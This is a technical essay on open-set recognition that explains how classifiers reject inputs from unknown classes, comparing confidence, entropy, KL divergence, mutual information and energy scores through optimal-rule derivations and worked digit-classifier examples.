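# Rejecting unknown classes with entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

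## The task, the terms and three measures from information theory

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Developers train an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of every class on its list and usually test it on new examples of those same classes. In use, it also receives inputs from outside the list. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits will eventually receive a letter, which it needs to reject while still classifying the digits.

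Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) tested this case in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. Their known classes, the ones with labelled training examples, were the ten handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset. An unknown class is any other class. Some of their networks also trained on letters as auxiliary outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes used to train a network to reject unknowns (many papers call them "known unknowns" or "background"). The test added characters that none of the networks had trained on, including Devanagari script.

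### Why a softmax always names a known class

A digit network ends in ten raw class scores, called logits, which can take any real value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $l_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$, then

$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}.$$

A smaller network that classifies only the digits 1, 4 and 7 might produce logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

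The outputs are always positive and sum to one. With ten classes, at least one output must be 0.1 or more, and picking the largest always yields a digit. No output stands for "none of these", so when the input is a letter, the softmax still divides all the probability among the digits. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so adding 5 to all three logits above leaves the outputs at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

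A classifier can reject inputs whose confidence, the largest softmax probability, falls below a threshold. This works only if the network spreads its probability across the classes when an input is unfamiliar. In the digit experiment, Dhamija and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training gave most Devanagari characters a high score for some digit, so a threshold strict enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the digits.

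### Two neighbouring tasks

Two other tasks use the same kind of score and threshold. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Selective classification, called failure prediction when the focus is on the score, abstains on inputs that the classifier would probably get wrong. The three tasks can require different decisions on the same image.

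| Input to a digit classifier | Open-set recognition | Out-of-distribution detection | Abstaining on likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A smudged 4 that the network reads as 9 | Accept (it is a digit) | Accept | Abstain |
| A 7 in an unusual style, read correctly | Accept | Reject, if the tester counts the style as a new distribution | Accept |
| A letter A | Reject | Reject | Abstain, if the task allows for such inputs at all |

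Surveys disagree on how much the first two tasks differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey organised by task, confines open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain and applies out-of-distribution detection to any foreign data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a difference in usual practice, with open-set researchers holding out some classes of one dataset as unknowns and out-of-distribution researchers taking theirs from a second dataset. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) also identifies the benchmark setup as the main difference.

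For someone building a classifier, the third row of the table matters more than the names. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, separate shifts that preserve the label from shifts that bring in a new class. In their example of a classifier of apes and bears, "ape" is still the correct answer for an ape of a breed missing from the training data, but neither label is correct for a meerkat or a photograph of a house number. A detector of changed distributions may reject all three, but in open-set recognition rejecting the ape is a mistake.

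Abstaining on likely errors is an older idea than open-set recognition. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that classifiers with a reject option look for ambiguity between known classes, a problem for which Chow derived optimal thresholds, whereas open-set recognition rejects an input because it belongs to no known class. Boult and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Learning and the Unknown*, writing that "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier that rejects only ambiguous inputs will therefore accept an unknown input that looks unambiguous.

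One score can still serve both purposes, but with some loss of performance. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two copies of a network on the hundred photographic classes of CIFAR-100, one with the ordinary loss and one with CutMix, a way of mixing training images. The CutMix network was better at flagging MNIST digits as foreign but worse at ranking its own errors. They therefore recommend two scores, each with its own threshold, to judge whether the input is foreign and whether the label is right. Adding the second score helped a good deal when the foreign inputs were very different from the known classes, but little when they were similar.

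### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task its first formal definition. Far from every training example, they argued, nobody has a good basis for assigning a known label. They called this region open space and defined the risk of labelling it as a share of volume:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains the open space and the training examples of that class. Since $f$ is always 0 or 1, each integral is the volume that the classifier accepts in the region it covers. If the classifier accepts 10 units of volume and 8 of them lie in open space, far from the data, the risk is 0.8.

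A straight boundary does very badly on this measure. Suppose a line separates the 7s from the 1s in a two-dimensional feature space, so that everything on one side counts as a 7 however far out it lies. Scheirer and colleagues put the training data in a ball of radius $r_y$, drew a bigger ball of radius $r_o$ around it, and found a risk of roughly $1-(r_y/r_o)^d$ in $d$ dimensions. With $d=2$ and an outer ball ten times as wide, that is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the outer ball grows. A slab between two parallel planes fills a vanishing share of the same ball, which is why their own method adds a second plane. They then defined open-set recognition as choosing $f$ to minimise

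$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f),$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts. Shrinking the accepted region lowers the first term and, once it starts cutting off training examples, raises the second.

A confidence threshold does not stop a classifier from accepting inputs in open space. In a network whose logits are weighted sums of the last layer's features, with no constant term, doubling every feature doubles every logit. For the image with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, doubling the features raises the confidence from 0.7 to 0.91, and tripling them raises it to 0.97. Confidence keeps rising farther out in that direction, so a threshold that accepts the image also accepts every point beyond it.

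Scheirer and colleagues offered their formula for open space risk as one possibility among several, and they left out class densities and prior probabilities. The formula is therefore a ratio of volumes and does not give the probability that the next letter will be accepted as a known class. A letter O can also fall among the zeros, where open space risk does not help. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, treat the formula as a qualitative description, which seems right, though they credit it with guiding a series of later algorithms.

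### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For the three-digit example, $H = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802$. A certain prediction has entropy 0, and the uniform distribution over three classes has the maximum, $\ln 3 = 1.099$. For ten digits the maximum is 2.303.

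Predictive entropy is the entropy of the softmax output for one input. In the digit experiment, an ordinary network had a mean predictive entropy of 0.015 nats on digits and 0.318 on Devanagari characters. The mean for the characters was still far below 2.303, the maximum for ten classes. Their standard deviation, 0.312, was almost as large as their mean, so many characters must have had entropies as low as those of digits.

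The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same classes:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the expected value of $\log(p/q)$ when the outcomes follow $p$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $u$ is uniform over the same three classes, then $D(p\,\|\,u) = 0.297$ nats and $D(u\,\|\,p) = 0.324$ nats. The order matters because the log ratios are weighted by the probabilities in the first distribution.

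The two orders can differ by much more. Let $q = (0.8, 0.2, 0)$. The third term of $D(p\,\|\,q)$ divides 0.1 by zero, so the divergence is infinite. In the other order, the third term is zero by the convention that $0 \ln 0 = 0$, and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is only 0.107. A softmax with finite logits never outputs an exact zero, but it can come close enough to make one order of the divergence very large while the other stays modest. Readers therefore need to know which distribution comes first when a method uses KL divergence.

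Mutual information involves two random variables. It is the average drop in the entropy of one from learning the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose the network receives one of two images with equal chance. It assigns the class probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to the first and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$ to the second. If we don't know which image it received, the label follows the average distribution, $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$, which has an entropy of 1.055 nats. If we do know, the entropy is 0.802 nats for either image. The mutual information between image and label is the difference, 0.253 nats. It also equals the average KL divergence from each image's distribution to the average one, with the image's distribution as the first argument. If the network gave both images the same probabilities, the mutual information would be zero, however uncertain those probabilities were.

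A single softmax output has an entropy, but mutual information is defined only between two variables. In work on rejection, the second variable may be the input, the network's internal representation of the input, or the choice of one model among several. These give different quantities with different uses, though all are called mutual information.

*Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning*, a review by Lin Wang from October 2025, gives the broadest version of the idea that these three measures could provide a common account of rejection. Wang (2025) argues that confidence thresholds and energy models work in practice but lack a unified mathematical foundation. Wang uses entropy to represent uncertainty about unknown categories, mutual information to represent the knowledge a model keeps about known ones, and KL divergence to represent how much adaptation new distributions require.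 The review builds on the information bottleneck, a training objective that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, under which a representation keeps information about the label and discards the rest of the input. Wang's central objective adds a term for unknown classes. Wang credits the open-world formulation to a different source in each of three places: Dziugaite and Roy (2018), Li and colleagues (2025) and Zhou and colleagues (2024).

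### Measuring a classifier that rejects

Take any score that is higher for more acceptable inputs, and accept an input when its score reaches a threshold $\theta$. Two errors are then possible. A false acceptance gives a known label to an input from an unknown class, as when a letter comes out as a 4. A false rejection turns away an input from a known class. Raising $\theta$ reduces false acceptances and adds false rejections. (Usage varies: Li and colleagues also count an accepted digit with the wrong label as a "false accept".)

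AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random known input scores as more acceptable than a random unknown one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of known ones.

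A model can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at a particular threshold. In *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), a test of recognising individual statues from photographs, one image model reached an AUROC of 0.896, but a threshold that accepted 90% of the known statues also accepted 38.3% of the unknown ones. AUROC and FPR95 can also rank methods differently. *Open Horizons* (2025) compares scores on one fixed image network, CLIP. One score is based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes. Its AUROC was 87.7%, slightly above the 87.5% of an energy score computed from the logits, but its FPR95 was worse, at 51.8% against 37.6%.

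Neither measure depends on whether the accepted digits have the right labels. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, tested several methods on Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Two had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.640 and 0.629. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known inputs, the first had a correct classification rate of 17% and the second 53%.

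The open-set classification rate curve, or OSCR curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, puts naming and rejecting in one picture. For each threshold it plots two rates, one from known inputs and one from unknown inputs:

- the correct classification rate is the share of known inputs whose true class has the highest probability, with that probability above $\theta$;
- the false positive rate is the share of unknown inputs whose highest probability is at least $\theta$, which is the false acceptance rate under another name.

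At the lowest threshold the system rejects nothing, and the correct classification rate equals ordinary accuracy on the known classes. The high-threshold end of the curve is usually more interesting. When the digit network with ordinary training was tested against Devanagari characters, its correct classification rate was 90% at a false positive rate of one in ten, 7.8% at one in a hundred, and zero at one in a thousand.

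## Which inputs ought to be rejected

A perfectly informed classifier would have access to the true probability of every class for each input, and to how often known and unknown classes produce inputs like it. No real classifier has this information, but working out which inputs the ideal one would reject shows which quantities a rejection score has to estimate.

### Chow's rule

Suppose at first that every input belongs to a known class. Chow worked out the best rule for this case in papers from 1957 and 1970. Let $\ell(y,\hat y)$ be the cost of giving the label $\hat y$ to an input of class $y$, and let $e_1$ be the cost of rejecting an input. The expected cost of the best available label is

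$$r(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,\hat y),$$

and Chow's rule rejects the input when $r(x)$ exceeds $e_1$.

When every wrong label costs 1 and every right one costs 0, $r(x)$ is one minus the largest class probability, and Chow's rule is a confidence threshold at $1 - e_1$. The image with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the digits 1, 4 and 7 has $r = 0.3$, so the rule rejects it if rejection costs 0.2 and accepts it if rejection costs 0.4. With unequal costs, $r(x)$ no longer depends only on the largest probability. If reading a 7 as a 1 costs 10 and every other mistake costs 1, the expected cost is 1.2 for the label 1, 0.9 for the label 7 and 0.8 for the label 4. The best label is then 4, although the image is most probably a 1.

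A rejection can be hard to weigh against a mistake, for instance when a mistake costs money and a rejection takes somebody's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied two aims that avoid this comparison. A developer can accept as many inputs as possible while keeping their average loss below a target, or accept at least a given share of inputs with the lowest average loss. They proved that a threshold on $r(x)$ is optimal for both aims, with a random choice for ties where necessary. The threshold is usually higher than the target. Accepting equal numbers of inputs with $r = 0$ and $r = 0.04$ gives an average of 0.02, so a developer who can tolerate 2% errors may accept some inputs with a 4% chance of error.

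A score therefore only has to rank inputs in the same order as $r(x)$. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives this ranking from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Under the lemma, the best score is a likelihood ratio, which divides how common an input is among those the classifier gets right by how common it is among those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is a constant times $(1-r)/r$ when every mistake has a loss of 1, so it falls as $r$ rises.

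### The optimal rule with unknown classes

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended Chow's setting to inputs that belong to no known class. They assume that a share $\pi$ of all inputs comes from unknown classes. Known inputs have density $p_I(x)$ and unknown ones have density $p_O(x)$. Two more costs are then necessary:

- $e_1$ is the cost of rejecting a known input, as before;
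- $e_2$ is the cost of accepting an unknown input;
- $e_3$ is the cost of rejecting an unknown input, which must be less than $e_2$.

The rule follows from comparing two expected costs at the same point $x$, each weighted by how often known and unknown inputs occur there. Accepting the input with its best label costs

$$\pi\,p_O(x)\,e_2 + (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x),$$

and rejecting it costs

$$\pi\,p_O(x)\,e_3 + (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,e_1.$$

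Here $r(x)$ is the expected cost of mislabelling if the input does belong to a known class. Accepting is at least as good when the first expression is no larger than the second. Subtracting the terms in $e_3$ and dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ gives the condition for accepting,

$$r(x) + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(e_2-e_3)\,g(x) \;\le\; e_1, \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}.$$

The density ratio $g(x)$ measures how much more common an input $x$ is among unknown inputs than among known ones. Where known inputs never occur, Franc and colleagues set $g$ to infinity, and the rule rejects the input. If $\pi = 0$, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. An accepted input gets the same label it would get if there were no unknown classes.

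If $\pi = 0.1$, $e_1 = 0.2$, $e_2 = 1$ and $e_3 = 0$, and every wrong label has a loss of 1, the weight on $g$ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111.

| Input | $r$ | $g$ | Left side | Decision at $e_1 = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear label, equally common among known and unknown inputs | 0.02 | 1 | 0.131 | Accept |
| Equally clear label, twice as common among unknown inputs | 0.02 | 2 | 0.242 | Reject |
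| Smudged digit, rare among unknown inputs | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.311 | Reject |
| Some doubt about the label, equally common among both | 0.15 | 1 | 0.261 | Reject |

The classifier's confidence in its label is 98% for both of the first two inputs, so no confidence threshold could accept one and reject the other. The last input is rejected because the uncertainty about its label and the chance that it comes from an unknown class add up to more than the limit, although either alone would be acceptable.

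The input with $g = 2$ is probably a digit, since its chance of being unknown is $0.1 \times 2 / (0.1 \times 2 + 0.9)$, about 18%. The rule still rejects it because the loss from accepting an unknown input is five times the loss from rejecting a known one. A developer who disagrees with the decision should recheck the losses, especially $e_3$. Setting $e_3 = 0$ assumes that rejecting a letter incurs no loss. If a person has to inspect every rejected image, at a loss of 0.2 each, then $e_3$ is also 0.2, the left side falls to 0.198, and the rule accepts the image.

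The share of unknown inputs matters even more. With $r = 0.02$ and the original costs, the rule accepts inputs up to $g = 1.62$ when one input in ten is unknown, up to 17.8 when one in a hundred is, and only up to 0.18 when half are. Franc and colleagues note that the benchmark data they used had an unrealistically high share of unknown inputs, more than half in some cases. A cutoff that minimises total cost on such a benchmark would reject far too many inputs in ordinary use.

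Developers who don't know $\pi$ can set limits on acceptance rates instead. The 2023 paper also minimizes the error on accepted known inputs while requiring the system to accept at least a given share of known inputs and at most a given share of unknown ones. The best rule is again a threshold on $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$ for some weight $\mu$, and it doesn't depend on $\pi$. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) keeps the minimum acceptance rate for known inputs but replaces the limit on unknown ones with a relative cost $\alpha$ for accepting them. The weight on $g$ becomes $\alpha\,t/(1-\alpha)$, where $t$ is the minimum acceptance rate. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, the weight is 0.9. All these versions need an estimate of $g$, and estimating it from known-class data alone requires further assumptions.

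### Doubt and unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity and doubt between known classes are thus separate grounds for rejection in the rule. As Hu (2011) explains in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, older work on pattern recognition called them "distance reject" and "ambiguity reject", with distance measured from the class means. The optimal rule needs more than distance, though. Rejecting inputs wherever known ones are sparse gives the same ranking as $g$ only if unknown inputs are equally dense everywhere, and letters, for example, are not spread evenly over the space of images.

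An artificial example in the 2023 paper shows how much the two grounds for rejection can differ. The input is a single number. Three known classes follow normal distributions centred at −1, 1 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unknown inputs cluster tightly around 3. One input in four is unknown. At 3, a known input would get the right label about 91% of the time, so a classifier that uses only $r$ would treat the input as easy to classify. But the unknown density there is about five times the known density, so the input has about a 63% chance of being unknown.

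Franc and colleagues compared thresholds on $g$, on $r$ and on a weighted sum of the two, requiring the system to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. Thresholding $r$ could not meet this requirement. Thresholding $g$ met it with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted known inputs, and the weighted sum lowered that rate to 13.3%. The score that best separated known from unknown inputs (an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.76 for $r$) was the worst at finding mistakes. They measured how well each score found mistakes with a metric they call OSCR. They divide by the accepted known inputs, whereas Dhamija and colleagues divide by all known inputs, so Franc and colleagues' figures are not comparable with the curve described earlier.

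On real images, combining two scores helped only slightly. One experiment used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, and combined confidence with a score based on distances to neighbouring training examples. The error on accepted known inputs was 0.676% with confidence alone, 0.665% with distances alone and 0.652% with both. The combination includes each single score as a special case, so it cannot do worse on the data used to choose its weight. These results support using two scores but give little reason to expect a large improvement when the classifier already makes few mistakes.

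### How normalising hides an unknown class

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived a matching rule from a different starting point, a limit on the total share of inputs that the system may reject. Their rule rejects when

$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\Bigl(1-\max_y p_I(y\mid x)\Bigr) + c_{out}\,g(x) > c_{in}.$$

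The constants $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ are the penalties for rejecting a known input and for accepting an unknown one. Setting $c_{out}$ to zero gives Chow's rule. Setting $c_{in}+c_{out}=1$ removes the term for uncertainty about the label and leaves a threshold on the density ratio. With $c_{in} = 0.153$ and $c_{out} = 0.085$, the formula gives the same boundary as the worked example above, up to rounding.

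A confidence threshold can fail even if the classifier has learned its own task perfectly. Suppose there are three known digits and one unknown class. An image has true probabilities of 0.098, 0.001 and 0.001 for the digits and 0.9 for the unknown class. A classifier trained only on digits learns the probabilities given that the image is a digit, which are the three digit probabilities divided by their sum, so it outputs 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Its confidence is 98%, although there is a 90% chance that the image is not a digit. Confidence can also be low for an image that is probably a digit. If the true probabilities are 0.3 for each digit and 0.1 for the unknown class, the classifier outputs one third for each digit. It gives the same output if they are 0.05 for each digit and 0.85 for the unknown class. No confidence threshold can separate these two images, although the first is probably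 a digit and the second probably isn't.

In this setting, the optimal rule rejects an input when the probability of the unknown class exceeds a fixed limit $t$. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this is the same as rejecting when the largest probability among the known classes, after normalising, is at least $1/(1-t)$ times its true value. They call this the exact opposite of rejecting low confidence. The algebra is correct, but the cutoff changes from input to input, so it doesn't follow that high confidence is generally a sign of an unknown class. It is safer to conclude that confidence omits information the optimal rule needs.

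Their experiments also show that a rule of the correct form can do worse than confidence alone when $g$ is poorly estimated. They combined confidence with existing scores for unfamiliar inputs and measured a weighted average of mislabelled known inputs and accepted unknown ones over many rejection rates, where lower is better. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on photographs of house numbers, confidence alone scored 0.318 and one combination scored 0.204. On images of textures, the same combination scored 0.461, against 0.350 for confidence alone. Confidence and predictive entropy mostly relate to $r$, while energy scores are often used as a substitute for the density of known inputs.

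### Maximising mutual information instead of stating costs

The rules so far need either costs or target error rates. Hu proposed choosing the decisions that carry the most information about the true label. Let $T$ be the true label, which takes one of $m$ known classes, and let $Y$ be the decision, which takes one of $m+1$ values because rejection counts as a decision. Hu's classifier maximises

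$$\frac{I(T;Y)}{H(T)},$$

the share of the label's entropy that the decision removes. The class frequencies fix $H(T)$, so this amounts to maximising the mutual information. Chow's rule can judge each input separately, but here the value depends on the full table of true labels against decisions, and the decision on one group of inputs affects the best decision on another.

In an example that Hu took from Chow, two classes are equally common. Class 1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and class 2 is uniform between 0.5 and 2.5. The overlap, between 0.5 and 1, contains half of class 1 and a quarter of class 2. Inputs outside the overlap are easy to label, but there are three options for those inside it.

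| Decision in the overlap | Mislabelled | Rejected | Share of label entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.549 |
| Class 2 | 25% | 0% | 0.311 |
| Reject | 0% | 37.5% | 0.656 |

Rejecting the overlap is the better choice, because the label of every accepted input is then certain and the only uncertainty left is within the rejected group, two thirds of which belong to class 1. Chow's rule would reject the overlap only if the penalty for a rejection were less than one third of the penalty for a mistake. Hu's classifier decides without using the ratio of these penalties.

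However, mutual information depends only on how the decisions divide the inputs, not on their labels. In another of Hu's cases, class 2 lies entirely within the range of class 1. Labelling the inner range as class 2 and rejecting it produce the same division and therefore the same mutual information, so a developer cannot use it to choose between them. Mutual information also cannot account for the drawbacks of rejection, since allowing one more decision never lowers the maximum mutual information.

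Hu's main argument for the mutual-information classifier is that it misses less of a rare class than a classifier that minimises total errors. Suppose two classes are normally distributed around −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and neither classifier can reject inputs. When the classes are equally common, the two classifiers behave identically and miss 15.9% of each class. When the second class makes up 1% of inputs, the error-minimising classifier misses 90.3% of it and the mutual-information classifier misses 33.1%. When it makes up one input in ten thousand, the error-minimising classifier misses almost 100% of it and the mutual-information classifier misses 34.5%.

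The drawback is that the method produces many false alarms. When the rare class makes up one in ten thousand inputs, the method wrongly assigns about 5.5% of all inputs to it, which is over 800 false alarms for every rare input it finds. Chow's framework would reach the same boundary if the penalty for missing a rare input were about 3,000 times the penalty for a false alarm. With the rare class at 1%, the implied ratio is only about 32. The method therefore implies penalties, but the class frequencies and the overlap between classes determine them, without anyone having to agree to them. Hu regards this as more objective, but it seems more like a disadvantage for a developer who knows roughly how serious each kind of mistake is.

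When the classifier can also reject, the implied costs are no longer unique. In one example, Hu recovered two sets of costs that produce identical decisions:

- both kinds of mistake cost 1, and rejecting an input costs 0.0376 for class 1 and 0.772 for class 2;
- rejecting costs 1 for either class, and a mistake costs 2.247 for class 1 and 7.069 for class 2.

Two thresholds determine every decision in a two-class problem, but three costs can still vary after setting the cost of correct labels to zero and fixing the unit. Many combinations of costs therefore give the same thresholds, so the costs cannot be uniquely inferred from a finished classifier, whether or not it was built using mutual information.

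Maximising information can also mean accepting many more errors. Hu considers two classes with the same centre, where a narrow class with 20% of the inputs sits inside a wide one with 80%. Minimising errors assigns every input to the wide class, which gives a 20% error rate and no information about the label. Maximising mutual information without rejection misses only 7.65% of the narrow class but mislabels 51.4% of all inputs. With rejection, it misses 4.1% of the narrow class, mislabels 32.4% of all inputs and rejects 29.1%. Hu considers the low miss rate worthwhile when the narrow class is the target, which is reasonable for a search but not for general labelling. These examples assume two classes, a single feature and exactly known distributions, and Hu describes both approaches in that form as more meaningful in theory than directly useful.

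A more basic limitation for open-set recognition is that $T$ covers only the known classes, so the table has no row for unknown inputs. Accepting or rejecting a letter therefore does not change the mutual information. When two normal classes have equal spread, Hu's classifier rejects a band between them and accepts everything outside it, so an input a thousand units beyond the second class still gets that class's label. Adding a row for unknown inputs would require their share $\pi$ and their density $p_O$, which the optimal rule also needs.

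## Scores computed from a trained classifier's outputs

A trained classifier outputs a vector of logits for every input. Several simple functions of those logits can serve as rejection scores, without retraining or examples of unknown classes. A developer who has only the classifier cannot compute the optimal rule, because it requires the density ratio $g$ and the true class probabilities, which the network does not supply.

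### Six scores from the same logits

Let $K$ be the number of known classes, $l_c$ the logit of class $c$, $p$ the softmax output and $u$ the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of $1/K$.

| Score | Formula | Reject when it is | Effect of adding a constant to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $\max_c p_c$ | low | none |
| Largest logit | $\max_c l_c$ | low | rises by the constant |
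| Free energy $F$ | $-\ln\sum_c e^{l_c}$ | high | falls by the constant |
| Predictive entropy $H(p)$ | $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$ | high | none |
| Divergence from uniform, $D(p\,\|\,u)$ | $\sum_c p_c\ln(Kp_c)$ | low | none |
| Divergence from uniform, $D(u\,\|\,p)$ | $-\frac1K\sum_c \ln(Kp_c)$ | low | none |

Papers usually report $-F$, so that a higher number means a more acceptable input. For the image with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0, $-F$ is 2.30. Adding 5 to all three logits raises $-F$ to 7.30 but leaves the softmax unchanged.

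### Exact links between the scores

Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\ln p_c = l_c + F,$$

and the links between the scores follow from this one line. Averaging both sides over the classes, with the probabilities $p$ as weights, gives

$$-F = \sum_c p_c\,l_c + H(p).$$

So $-F$ is the expected logit plus the entropy. If two inputs have the same expected logit, the one with the more uncertain prediction has the higher $-F$, so an energy threshold accepts it more readily, while an entropy threshold rejects it more readily.

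The divergence $D(p\,\|\,u)$ is simpler. Expanding its logarithm gives

$$D(p\,\|\,u) = \ln K - H(p).$$

Since $K$ is fixed for a given classifier, rejecting inputs with a small $D(p\,\|\,u)$ is the same as rejecting inputs with a high entropy.

Averaging $\ln p_c$ with equal weights instead gives the divergence in the other order:

$$D(u\,\|\,p) = -F - \bar l - \ln K,$$

where $\bar l$ is the mean logit. If the mean logit is zero for every input, $D(u\,\|\,p)$ and energy rank inputs identically. A developer can always arrange this by subtracting each input's mean logit, which changes no prediction.

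Ordinary training also tends to make the mean logit constant across inputs. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p$ minus a vector with a 1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere, and its entries sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, pulls that sum towards zero. (Optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately don't preserve the sum exactly.) Once the mean logit is constant, energy adds no information to the full softmax output. It averages the log probabilities of all classes with equal weight, so very small probabilities count heavily.

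One more link concerns the class with the largest logit:

$$-F = \max_c l_c - \ln\max_c p_c.$$

Confidence is at least $1/K$, so the last term adds between 0 and $\ln K$. Energy and the largest logit can therefore differ by at most 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) derived this link in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and used it to criticise confidence. Log confidence equals $F$ plus the largest logit. Known inputs tend to have a lower $F$ and a higher largest logit, so the two differences partly cancel in the sum.

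With two classes, confidence and entropy always rank inputs the same way, because the larger probability determines the smaller one and entropy falls as the larger one rises. With three or more classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. At a confidence of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 if one other class has all the remaining probability. If all the other classes share it equally, the entropy is 1.040 with three classes and 4.15 with a thousand.

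In practice the two scores often perform similarly when there are few classes. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both for six groups of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as unknown inputs. Entropy had the higher AUROC every time, but only by 0.15 to 0.54 points. Retraining the ordinary network with different random seeds changed the results far more, and entropy's AUROC on the house numbers had a standard deviation of 3.43 points. The overconfidence seen in the digit experiment also affects both scores. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) likewise found that training with the ordinary softmax loss gives outputs with low mean entropy.

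### Four images on which the scores disagree

Consider a network that classifies only the digits 1, 7 and 4, in that order, and four made-up logit vectors.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Entropy | $-F$ | Largest logit | $D(u\,\|\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0, 0) | 0.9993 | 0.006 | 8.00 | 8 | 4.24 |
| B | (4, −4, −4) | 0.9993 | 0.006 | 4.00 | 4 | 4.24 |
| C | (8, 8, 0) | 0.500 | 0.695 | 8.69 | 8 | 2.26 |
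| D | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.975 | 1.55 | 1 | 0.12 |

Image A is a clear 1, and every score gives it a good value.

Image B's three logits are each 4 lower than A's, so the differences between them are the same. B could be a letter with a single upright stroke, which looks more like a 1 than a 7 or a 4, but not much like any of them. Confidence and entropy are the same for both images, so any threshold on them that accepts A also wrongly accepts the letter. An energy threshold between 4 and 8 rejects it. But B could also be a 1 written in faint pencil, which the energy threshold would wrongly reject.

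Image C has strong evidence for two digits, like a badly written 1 that could pass for a 7. It is a digit, so open-set recognition should accept it. Of the four images, C has the worst confidence score but the best energy score, ahead of even the clear 1. The expected logits of A and C are almost equal, at 7.995 and 7.999, so nearly all of C's advantage comes from its higher entropy. Whichever digit the network picks for C, it has about a 50% chance of being wrong, which an energy threshold doesn't account for. Energy also errs if C is an unknown character that combines features of a 1 and a 7.

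Image D represents a letter such as W and has little evidence for any class. It has higher confidence than C, the ambiguous digit, so any confidence threshold that accepts C also accepts D. But C has lower entropy than D, because C's probability is divided between two classes and D's is spread over three.

An energy threshold of 6 would accept A and C and reject B and D, which is right if B and D are letters. No threshold on a score computed from the softmax can accept A and reject B, because they have the same softmax output. However, subtracting the mean logit from each vector changes $-F$ to 5.33 for A and B, 3.36 for C and 1.22 for D, without changing the classifier's predictions. Energy then ranks the images in the same order as $D(u\,\|\,p)$. C is now below A, and energy no longer separates A from B.

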